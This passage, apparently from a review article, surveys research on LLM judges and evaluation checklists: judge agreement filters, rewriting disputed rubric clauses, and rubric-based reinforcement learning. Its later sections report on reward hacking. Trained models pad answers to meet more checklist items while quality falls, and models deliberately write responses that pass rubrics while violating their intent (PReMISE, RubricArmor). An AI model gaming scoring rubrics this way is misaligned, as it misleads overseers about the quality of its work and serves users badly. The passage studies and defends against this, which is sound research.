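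When both groups were unanimous, they gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. This is reassuring, but the figure excludes every case where members of either group disagreed. Luan and colleagues call the items that pass their filter "gold" because the verdicts are reproducible and help to separate systems, but they do not claim that each item is correct.

### Why unanimity discards clear items

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, shows that a small rate of judging errors could produce the same low survival rate as ambiguity in three-quarters of the generated items.

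Suppose that every item is perfectly clear, but each of K judges independently gives the wrong verdict with probability ε. The judges agree on a response if they are all right or all wrong, which has probability

ρ = (1 − ε)ᴷ + εᴷ

The item survives only if the judges agree on the responses of all M systems, which has probability ρᴹ. With three judges and an error rate of 4.5%, ρ is 0.871. For ten systems, 0.871¹⁰ is about 25%, almost exactly the survival rate Luan and colleagues observed. With 40 systems, only 0.4% of the same perfectly clear items would survive, because each extra system gives the judges another chance to make a mistake.

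Judges apply some real items more consistently than others. Chen and colleagues examined 843 of the financial items and found that the judges were unanimous on a single report 80% of the time. The share of items that survived fell to 50% with four reports and 25% with twelve. The formula, fitted to the same data, predicted 88% for one report and 21.5% for twelve. Survival started lower and fell more slowly than predicted, which would be expected if the judges split often on some items and rarely on others.

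### Estimating how consistently judges apply an item

CalibratedRubric replaces the unanimity rule with an estimate of how often the judges agree on an item. Each response counts as one trial, in which the judges either all agree or do not. The unknown probability of agreement starts with a Beta(α, β) prior, a distribution that represents what is known before any trials. After the trials, the estimate is

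q = (α + n_agree) ÷ (α + β + n_total)

where n_agree is the number of responses on which all the judges agree and n_total is the number they have judged. The researchers set α and β to 1, which has the same effect as starting with one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement.

Suppose three judges apply an item to ten responses and agree on nine. The estimate is (1 + 9) ÷ (2 + 10) = 0.83, so the item passes the strictest threshold the researchers tried, 0.80. If the judges agree on only eight, the estimate is 0.75 and the item fails. If they apply it to only two responses and agree on both, the estimate is also 0.75, because two trials are not much evidence.

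The next table applies both rules to a perfectly clear item, with three judges who each make independent errors 4.5% of the time.

| Systems scored | Chance of surviving the unanimity rule | Chance of an estimate of at least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 62% |
| 20 | 6% | 75% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 86% |

Adding systems now helps the item, because its estimate settles near the true agreement rate of 0.87.

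The researchers tested the filter on JudgmentBench, the benchmark of legal tasks, which has human labels. The filter did not use these labels, but it raised agreement between them and the judges' majority verdict from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743.

The rise in kappa is weaker evidence of clarity than it seems, because the second figure covers only the items that the filter kept. A filter that discarded valid but difficult items would also raise kappa. The paper does not report how many of the legal items the filter kept, but the same threshold removed more than half of the items in two sets of financial tasks.

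The estimates also only weakly predict which legal items the judges got right. Their correlation with human agreement was 0.127. On the financial tasks, the correlations were 0.589 and 0.558, but models produced the reference labels there, so those figures partly measure agreement between models.

A consensus filter cannot detect some of the remaining errors, because judges that are all too lenient about an item will agree on it. The judges passed between 55.6% and 62.9% of the JudgmentBench cases, compared with 47.1% under the human labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors can inflate apparent consensus. They found no gain on two benchmarks that had only two judges, and they recommend at least three.

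### Judges also disagree about clear items

If ambiguity caused most disagreements, judges should nearly always agree once ambiguous items are removed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* provides a test of this. Before comparing judges, the researchers removed items that were ambiguous, bundled several conditions, repeated another item or could not be checked from the evidence. Their final set includes 843 items from OctoBench, each paired with a new trajectory and a human label.

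The best judge on these items, GPT-5.4, had a balanced accuracy of 89.4% (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet items). People also found the task hard, and one of the two groups that labelled the items scored 86.2% against the final labels. The trajectories average about 49,000 tokens, so a reader can understand an item and still miss the relevant tool call.

Strong judges also made different mistakes. Among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two judges' errors was 20.6% on the coding items and 16.1% on items about research reports. On the coding items, GPT-5.4 was strict and often applied conditional items when their conditions had not been met, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. As a rough illustration, three judges that were each right 87% of the time and made independent errors would disagree on 34% of clear items.

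Running one judge several times does not solve this problem. When GPT-OSS-120B judged a sample of the coding items nine times, it was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of them. A single vote on those items was correct 10.5% of the time, but the majority of nine votes was, by definition, always wrong. Repeated voting therefore made the verdicts on those items more stable and less accurate.

Disagreement can also come from how the judge receives the items. On the same sample, with the same item wording, GLM-5.1's score fell by 23 points when each request contained four items instead of one, and by 35 points when it contained five. A benchmark that sends a whole checklist to the judge at once may therefore have disagreements that rewriting the items would not remove.

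*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with the yes-or-no questions from InFoBench. It used Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order the same responses, to measure GPT-4o's agreement with people. Tau was 0.464 when GPT-4o answered each question separately and 0.167 when it answered them all together. In the second case, it leaned heavily towards "yes".

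They also tested changes to the rubric itself, mainly on student essays. Adding context and three scored examples, and judging each quality separately, raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 qualities tested. On word choice in one set of essays, tau rose from 0.452 with separate questions alone to 0.554 with the additions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the same additions lowered it from 0.547 to 0.507. On InFoBench, the examples made little difference, perhaps because they didn't illustrate the questions being judged.

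Splitting a rubric into parts did not reliably help either. Agreement was mostly higher for separate qualities than for the overall score when the overall rubric was complicated, and mostly lower when it was simple. The comparison is imperfect because different human raters gave the overall and separate scores. Huynh and colleagues used judges from 2024, so these effects may differ in size for current models. Judging several items at once still had a drawback in the agent study, which used much newer models.

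### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Discarding contested items cannot show whether the disagreement came from their wording. A more direct test is to rewrite them and see whether the verdicts improve. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, did this with five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used three datasets with human labels:

- SummEval contains summaries of news articles, which experts rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities.
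- The HealthBench data contains medical conversations, with physicians' verdicts on whether each response met a criterion.
- USR contains chatbot replies, which annotators rated on six qualities.

The researchers divided the rubrics into 75 clauses. The judges applied every clause to a development sample, and the researchers calculated how often each pair of judges disagreed. From each rubric, they selected the most contested clauses, taking at most half of its clauses and no more than five.

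Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote each selected clause. It received the cases on which the judges had disagreed, along with their reasons, but no human labels. The new clause could include some unanimous cases as examples if the sample contained both cases that all five judges had passed and cases that all five had failed.

Almost any edit that adds examples might increase agreement, so the researchers added a control. They had selected 23 clauses to rewrite, so they randomly chose another 23 from the rest and had the same model rewrite them with the same instructions. The judges then scored new cases under six conditions, including the original rubric and the two edited ones, for a total of 129,770 requests.

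Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation. They counted a change in the judges' agreement as an effect only if Krippendorff's alpha changed by at least 0.05 and the 95% interval excluded zero.

| Dataset | Change in judges' alpha from the original rubric | Difference in alpha from the control | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
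| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The last column uses a different measure for each dataset: Kendall's tau for SummEval, F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's rank correlation for USR.

On SummEval, the judges agreed more after the model rewrote the contested clauses, while rewriting other clauses had little effect. The contested clauses therefore contained wording that the judges interpreted differently. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change (interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, no measure met the criteria for an effect.

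On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly less after edits to the contested clauses than after edits to the control clauses. The difference was 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR. None of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero, but there is no sign that greater agreement among the judges brought them closer to people.

Han and Kim offer a plausible explanation. Disagreement shows that a clause has more than one reading, but it does not show which reading the annotators had in mind. In the online shop example, an editor might rewrite "leaves the JSON export unchanged" as "does not change any code in the JSON export". The judges will then probably agree, but if the user cared only about the output, they will wrongly fail agents that changed the code without changing the output. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear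 clauses, then using the original instructions or a few human labels to settle what those clauses mean.

The experiment is a limited test for checklists. HealthBench has the most checklist-like criteria, but the model rewrote only 5 of its 34, and these covered 15% of the cases. None of the five came with examples. The editor and three of the judges were Claude models, which may read a clause the same way.

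Human labels are also an imperfect standard. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that, across three benchmarks, human raters had only partial consensus on 29% to 60% of items and low consensus on 3% to 50%. If annotators disagreed about a clause, improving it might not increase the judges' agreement with the annotators' average rating.

These results are compatible with the gain from CalibratedRubric. Removing contested items can raise agreement with people on the remaining items, even if none of them has improved. Rewriting an item improves its validity only if the new wording matches the intended requirement.

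### When judges agree on the wrong thing

Judges can agree on a wrong verdict, as they did on a negated HealthBench criterion. A response should meet this criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a check before their main experiment, Han and Kim used a response that contained only follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which come from different companies, both wrongly marked the criterion as met. In its explanation, Haiku correctly identified the failure but treated "met" as meaning that the failure had occurred.

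Agreement between judges is more trustworthy for verifiable items than for subjective ones. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people scored the same answers to cultural questions with three rubrics. On the most verifiable rubric, agreement between the judges and the people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On the two subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66% as high.

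Selecting items for agreement can also let in items that do not fit the task. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model propose revisions to criteria and compared several ways of choosing among them. Variation between judges was lowest when the researchers chose the revisions that best separated responses and received the most consistent scores. However, 17.84% of those revisions failed a check on whether they still fitted the task. Applying that check first raised the variation only slightly, from 0.251 to 0.263.

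*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics that judges apply consistently are also hard to exploit. Each rubric was meant for use with many prompts, and judges scored each criterion from 0 to 10. For every criterion, one model wrote 500 responses that aimed for a high score while violating the criterion's intent. A judge scored them, and another model, which did not see the scores, decided whether the high-scoring responses were exploits. The fool rate is the share of all these responses that scored at least 7 and were found to be exploits.

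In the clearest comparison, judges agreed almost equally well on two rubrics for the same set of chatbot conversations, with an alpha of 0.805 for one from a method called Inverse CAI and 0.811 for one from AgentEval. But the fool rate was 68.7% for the Inverse CAI rubric and 29.5% for the AgentEval rubric. Agreement on ordinary responses therefore did not show that one rubric was much easier to exploit than the other.

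The repairs in *PReMISE* support the same conclusion. A model rewrote the criteria to close loopholes, for example by adding a clause about what not to reward. One set of repairs reduced the average fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell slightly from 0.531 to 0.519. A more aggressive set reduced the fool rate to 29.9%, but alpha fell to 0.488. A developer who accepted only changes that increased agreement would have rejected both sets.

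The fool rates are probably too high. In a check by Roy and colleagues, a majority of three human annotators confirmed 72.7% of the exploits that the verifying model had flagged. But the gap between the two rubrics is so large that this error alone probably doesn't explain it.

### What agreement can establish about each criterion

Disagreement between judges is most useful for choosing which items to read for ambiguity. A reviewer can compare the judges' explanations to see whether they understood the item differently or one of them missed evidence. Agreement is weaker evidence that an item is clear, especially if the judges are similar. On every dataset in Han and Kim's experiment, the three Claude judges agreed with one another more than three small models from different companies did, although the two groups also differed in model size. A panel of models from several developers is therefore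 a better test, but a person should still check some of the items on which all the judges agree.

Agreement can be good evidence that an item is binary-decidable, but only if the judges see borderline cases. Suppose every agent's CSV export finishes in a tenth of a second. All the judges will pass "the CSV export runs quickly", even though the item has no threshold. The same thing may have happened in *FinResearchBench II*. Of the items left after the unanimity filter, 1,087 did not distinguish between the ten reports, and every report passed 1,056 of those. Some of these items may be decidable, but the reports may never have come close to failing them. A stronger test would give the judges a series of exports that take progressively longer and check whether all the judges switch from pass to fail at the same point.

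Agreement between judges is no evidence that a requirement comes from the agent's instructions, since judges will agree even on the item about the `csv` module, which the instructions didn't ask for. It is slightly better evidence that judges have the information they need to reach a verdict. If the expected order totals are missing, some judges may guess and disagree. But they may also all assume that plausible totals are correct, and then they will agree despite the missing information.

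This test also can't detect duplicates, because it examines one item at a time. If judges agree on whether every new public function has a docstring, they will also agree on a paraphrase of that item, and a filter based on agreement will keep both. Adding a copy of the most consistent item would even raise the checklist's average agreement.

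## Effects on choosing between responses and on training

If valid items matter in practice, a judge using them should pick the better of two responses more often, and a model trained on them should give better answers. Researchers have measured both effects, but the results also depend on the judge, the task and how much of the task the checklist covers, so a gain seldom shows which property of the items produced it.

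### Splitting, filtering and reweighting items

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested a method with five steps:

1. The generator reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes items.
2. If more than two of the eight responses pass an item, the generator writes two narrower ones, because an item that most responses pass does little to separate them.
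3. Filters remove an item if it favours responses from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over those from a stronger one (GPT-4o), contradicts another item, or largely repeats one.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. A formula lowers the weights of items whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together.

The researchers justify these steps with an upper bound on the chance that a checklist picks the wrong response. In the simplest case, m items have equal weight. Each favours the better response by an average amount μ, with noise of standard deviation σ, and the noise in any two items has a correlation of ρ. Then

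P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−mμ² ÷ (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

The term in square brackets is the design effect again, so extra items add little if they are correlated. On one benchmark, the method lengthened the average checklist from 7.4 items to about 20. If ρ were 0.3, the effective number of items would rise only from 2.5 to 3.0.

The fifth step sets the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the items' verdicts and **1** is a column of ones. This only partly corrects for duplicates. Two near-copies would each get about 0.71 times the weight of an independent item, so their shared requirement would still count about 1.4 times as much as an independent item's. The formula also lowers the weight of distinct requirements that good responses tend to meet together.

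Shen and colleagues tested the checklists on two sets of response pairs. JudgeBench has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. PPE has about 10,200 pairs that people compared on a public website. The table shows how often two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, chose the better response. Each judge used checklist items it had written.

| Checklist | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
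|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Split and filtered, weights chosen by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Split and filtered, correlated items discounted | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

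### Why a simple checklist made the judge worse

With items written from the prompt alone, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% to 42.9%, which is worse than guessing. Ties may be part of the reason. The method picks a response only if it scores strictly higher than the other, and broad items that both responses pass produce equal scores. If ties count as errors, accuracy can fall below 50% even though the items don't favour wrong answers. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ties half credit, and its checklists written from the prompt alone picked the better response in about 62% of JudgeBench pairs, although it used different models.

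Besides any faults in the items, the judge's instructions may have contributed to the fall. Shen and colleagues told the judge to apply each item strictly and to ignore its own knowledge. A judge without a checklist can work out which answer to a mathematics question is right, but a judge following these instructions can do so only if an item contains enough of the solution.

### What each step added

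Including sample responses made the largest difference, adding 23.9 points to GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, the complete method reached only 62.3%, less than the unrefined items with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that diverse styles of reasoning help the generator. But samples from Gemini alone gave 72.4%, almost as good as the mixture, so the quality of Gemini's answers may matter more than diversity.

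Splitting and filtering together added another 3.2 points, which is only about 11 of the 350 pairs. The gain of 6.5 points on PPE is stronger evidence because that benchmark is much larger. But the researchers never removed the splitting or any one filter separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

They did test the weighting separately. Discounting correlated items added 2.5 to 3.7 points over equal weights in the table's four columns. The advantage grew to 6.8 points when the method continued until the filters had rejected 20 proposals. At that setting, accuracy with equal weights was 66.3%, no better than with the unrefined items.

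Yang and colleagues also ran the equal-weight version of the method with newer models. It beat direct generation by 2.0 points on average across nine test sets, but accuracy fell from 64.4% to 60.0% on chat and from 89.9% to 80.9% on safety. Shen and colleagues had warned that their weak-model filter can fail where people prefer caution or brevity, and had recommended switching it off for such tasks.

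The published examples also show that a checklist can improve accuracy on a benchmark and still contain invalid items. One user wanted a sales email as short as possible. The first checklist had seven items, including a 100-word limit. The refined one has 30 items and no word limit. It rewards an analogy, a case study, statistics and placeholders for names, and has two separate items about search rankings. In another prompt, the user says that there are ten apples today and that someone ate one yesterday, then asks how many are left. The refined checklist rewards a "creative interpretation" of the scenario, so the correct answer, ten, loses points if it has no story.

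### Human-written items with the same judge

A more direct test keeps the judge the same and changes only who writes the checklist items. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,147 response pairs. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote items without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Each of seven judges then chose between the responses with no checklist, with one it had generated, and with the human-written one.

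| Judge | No checklist | Generated checklist | Human-written checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human-written items than with generated ones. Generating more items did not close the gap. With only two randomly chosen human-written items per prompt, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 58.0% with a full generated checklist.

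In one prompt, the user gives a sum of 120,000 and a period of 30 years and asks what the savings will be, but doesn't give an interest rate. The human-written items reward a response that asks for the rate, while the generated items check the arithmetic. The judge using the generated items therefore preferred a response that assumed a rate of 3%.

Missing requirements probably account for much of the gap. Five generation methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human-written items. Zhang and colleagues also rated a sample of items on how strict and how necessary they were. Strict but unnecessary items made up 13.7% of the generated sample and 8.4% of the human-written one. That difference seems too small to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

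The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers favoured pairs that tend to mislead judges, such as those where the worse response was longer or better formatted. The comparison also can't separate the effect of coverage from the effects of clarity and grounding, because human-written and generated items differ in all three.

Good items did not remove the judge's own errors either. A judge sometimes identified that a response failed an essential item but chose it anyway for its better explanation. When both responses passed every item, the judge sometimes invented a reason to prefer one.

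### Resemblance to human-written items

If human-written items work better, a generator could learn to imitate them. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested several ways of doing this with Qwen3-14B on 300 HealthBench conversations. The table compares two measures of how closely the generated items resembled the physicians' items with one measure of usefulness, which is how well scores from the generated items tracked scores from the physicians' items on the same responses.

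| How the model generated items | Similar meaning (0 to 1) | Shared wording (0 to 1) | Correlation with scores from physicians' items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.521 | 0.192 | 0.426 |
| With random examples | 0.548 | 0.237 | 0.466 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.551 | 0.248 | 0.331 |
| After training to copy physicians' items | 0.481 | 0.253 | 0.457 |
| With examples from similar conversations | 0.567 | 0.269 | 0.545 |

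The reward for reinforcement learning gave the most weight to how closely the items resembled the physicians' items. Training with this reward made the items more similar in both meaning and wording, but their scores tracked the physicians' scores less well. With 300 conversations, some of that drop could be due to chance. Resemblance was an unreliable indicator of how well the scores would agree, although the method with the most similar items also had the highest correlation.

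One of Dhole's examples suggests a reason. HealthBench deducts points when a response meets an item that describes bad behaviour. In a checklist generated from instructions alone, all five items with negative points describe good behaviour, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications". A careful response would meet that item and lose four points. The similarity measures compare only the text of the items, so they cannot detect that the points have the wrong sign.

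With examples from similar conversations, the checklists were the most useful in the experiment but worse on non-duplication. The share of physicians' items with no close match fell from 56.4% to 41.2%, but the share of overlapping pairs of items within the generated checklists rose from 12.6% to 17.0%.

### Whether checklists help at all

Furuhashi and colleagues questioned whether a judge always needs a checklist. Eight judges each evaluated every case ten times without a checklist. The researchers then supplied one only where a judge's ten answers were inconsistent. This selective use gave a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and generation method when the task was to choose between two responses, but no significant improvement when the task was to rate one response from 1 to 5.

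They also removed items one at a time to see whether the scores of a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, moved closer to the human scores. In checklists that had made agreement worse, removing an item improved agreement for about 41% of items on one dataset and 42% on the other. An improvement does not necessarily mean the item was faulty, because removing an irrelevant item could also move the score either way by chance. Most of the changes were small.

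The researchers read a sample of the items whose removal had improved agreement with human ratings and considered over 85% of them usable. Of those, 77% overlapped with criteria that people had written. A reasonable item can therefore lower agreement, perhaps because the raters gave that requirement little weight or applied it inconsistently. Deleting every such item would remove valid requirements to match noisy ratings.

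### How reward can rise while quality falls

Gaps in a checklist matter more in training than in a single evaluation. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the checklist omits an important requirement, the model can violate it without losing points. If an item is loosely worded, the model can learn the easiest way to pass it. A response in a single evaluation might exploit such a gap by accident, but training repeatedly reinforces responses that do.

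In an example from Yang and colleagues, a question asks for the capital of France, and the only checklist item is whether the response names Paris. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

Most checklist items check that something is present, so a longer answer has more chances to pass and little risk of losing points. Ryu and colleagues measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts with different rewards. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained models' responses with those of the starting model, without using a checklist. Here, precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

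| Reward | Weighted share of items met | Precision | Preferred to the starting model | Length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Items met | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Items met, with two general items added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Items met and precision, with necessity judged directly | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 1.8 |
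| Items met and precision, with necessity based on credits | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

With the usual reward, the model met many more items, but GPT-5.4 almost never preferred its answers. A weak judge does not explain this kind of result. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had three frontier models compare a trained model with the same model before training in a medical experiment. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they did not.

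Adding general items helped little. Ryu and colleagues added two, one of which required every part of a response to be necessary, with nothing repeated, padded or tangential. A response fails this item if it contains a single unnecessary sentence, so a model that cuts half its padding may score no higher.

The researchers' own method, FORK, scores each sentence. It gives each checklist item one credit and divides that credit equally among the sentences that address the item, so four sentences making the same point get a quarter each. A sentence counts towards precision if its total credit reaches a threshold and it is factually correct. In a check on 40 responses, the researchers deleted sentences, starting with those FORK had marked as unnecessary. The share of items met barely fell until they had removed 40% of the sentences.

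The reward is then the harmonic mean of precision and the share of items met. For example, a response that meets 80% of the items with 30% precision scores 0.44, while one that meets 70% with 60% precision scores 0.65. A reward based only on items met would rank the first response higher.

The size of the problem varied by subject. On science prompts, GPT-5.4 still chose the model trained with the usual reward in 38.6% of comparisons. The credit system's advantage is also uncertain, because medical responses from the two precision methods did about equally well (84.6% and 84.8%) when the final comparison used different instructions.

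Another remedy, from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to randomly omit some items at each training step so that the model cannot easily exploit a fixed checklist. Neither this method nor FORK requires repairing the items.

### Repairing checklists before training

Yang and colleagues instead search for gaps in the checklist before training begins. In each round of their method, RubricArmor, one model writes a response that is meant to pass every item but serve the user badly. If the response gets full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the checklist. RubricArmor keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses points and a reviewing model finds that the other valid items are intact.

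The method raised average accuracy on the nine test sets from 70.1% with directly generated checklists to 77.1%. The number of items hardly changed, rising from 4.36 to 4.66 on JudgeBench, so longer checklists do not explain the gain.

Concrete bad responses were important for accuracy. When a model only described possible defects, average accuracy was 71.7%, and on one set of difficult chats it was lower than with direct generation. When the model wrote responses that passed the checklist but had no deliberate defect, the average was 72.8%. The reviewing stage is still a weak point, because the checklist can gain an unnecessary demand if the judge wrongly confirms a defect.

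In training, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models, but the size of the benefit varied greatly. On one chat benchmark that adjusts for response length, Qwen2.5-3B had a win rate of 24.3% after training with the repaired checklists and 18.2% with the directly generated ones. For Qwen3-4B, the win rates were 42.4% and 41.7%.

Shen and colleagues also trained models with their refined checklists. Qwen3-4B's reward rose by about 150% to 160% with these checklists and by 10% to 20% with earlier checklist methods, but the percentages are not comparable because each method measures reward with its own items. On BiGGen Bench, a separate benchmark with fixed criteria, the model scored 82.8% with the refined checklists and 79.2% with the unrefined ones. This 3.6-point gain is useful, but much smaller than the difference in reward suggests.

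### Which comparisons isolate one cause

Experiments can isolate the effect of the scoring rule by keeping the checklist items fixed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) keeps the criteria and training algorithm the same and changes only how the verdicts on individual items are combined into a score. When points are simply added up, minor items can outweigh an essential one. If an essential item is worth five points and six minor items are worth one each, a response that meets only the minor items scores 6 out of 11, while one that meets only the essential item scores 5. One way to limit this problem is to give credit only when a response meets every item in a group.

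| Comparison | What changed | Does it isolate one cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and discounted weights (Shen and colleagues) | The weights | Yes, the treatment of correlated items |
| Separate and grouped scoring (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | How verdicts combine | Yes, the scoring rule |
| Checklists with and without one item (Furuhashi and colleagues) | One item | Partly: it isolates the item but not the fault in it |
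| Unrefined and refined items (Shen and colleagues) | Breadth, overlap, number and direction of items | No |
| Generated and human-written items (Zhang and colleagues) | Who wrote the items | No: coverage, clarity and grounding may all differ |
| Checklists before and after repair (Yang and colleagues) | Missing and loosely worded items | No |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of ambiguity, decidability or grounding. The weak correlation that Qi and colleagues found between a rubric's failure count and judge errors doesn't isolate them either.

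Researchers could fill this gap by planting one kind of fault in the checklists and giving the same judge the same response pairs before and after. With as many pairs as PPE has, they could detect a change in accuracy of about 1.3 points. They would need to vary the share of faulty items, because a realistic share may have only a small effect. Testing the effect on training would take more compute, since they would need separate runs for each kind of fault, repeated to distinguish its effect from ordinary variation between runs.
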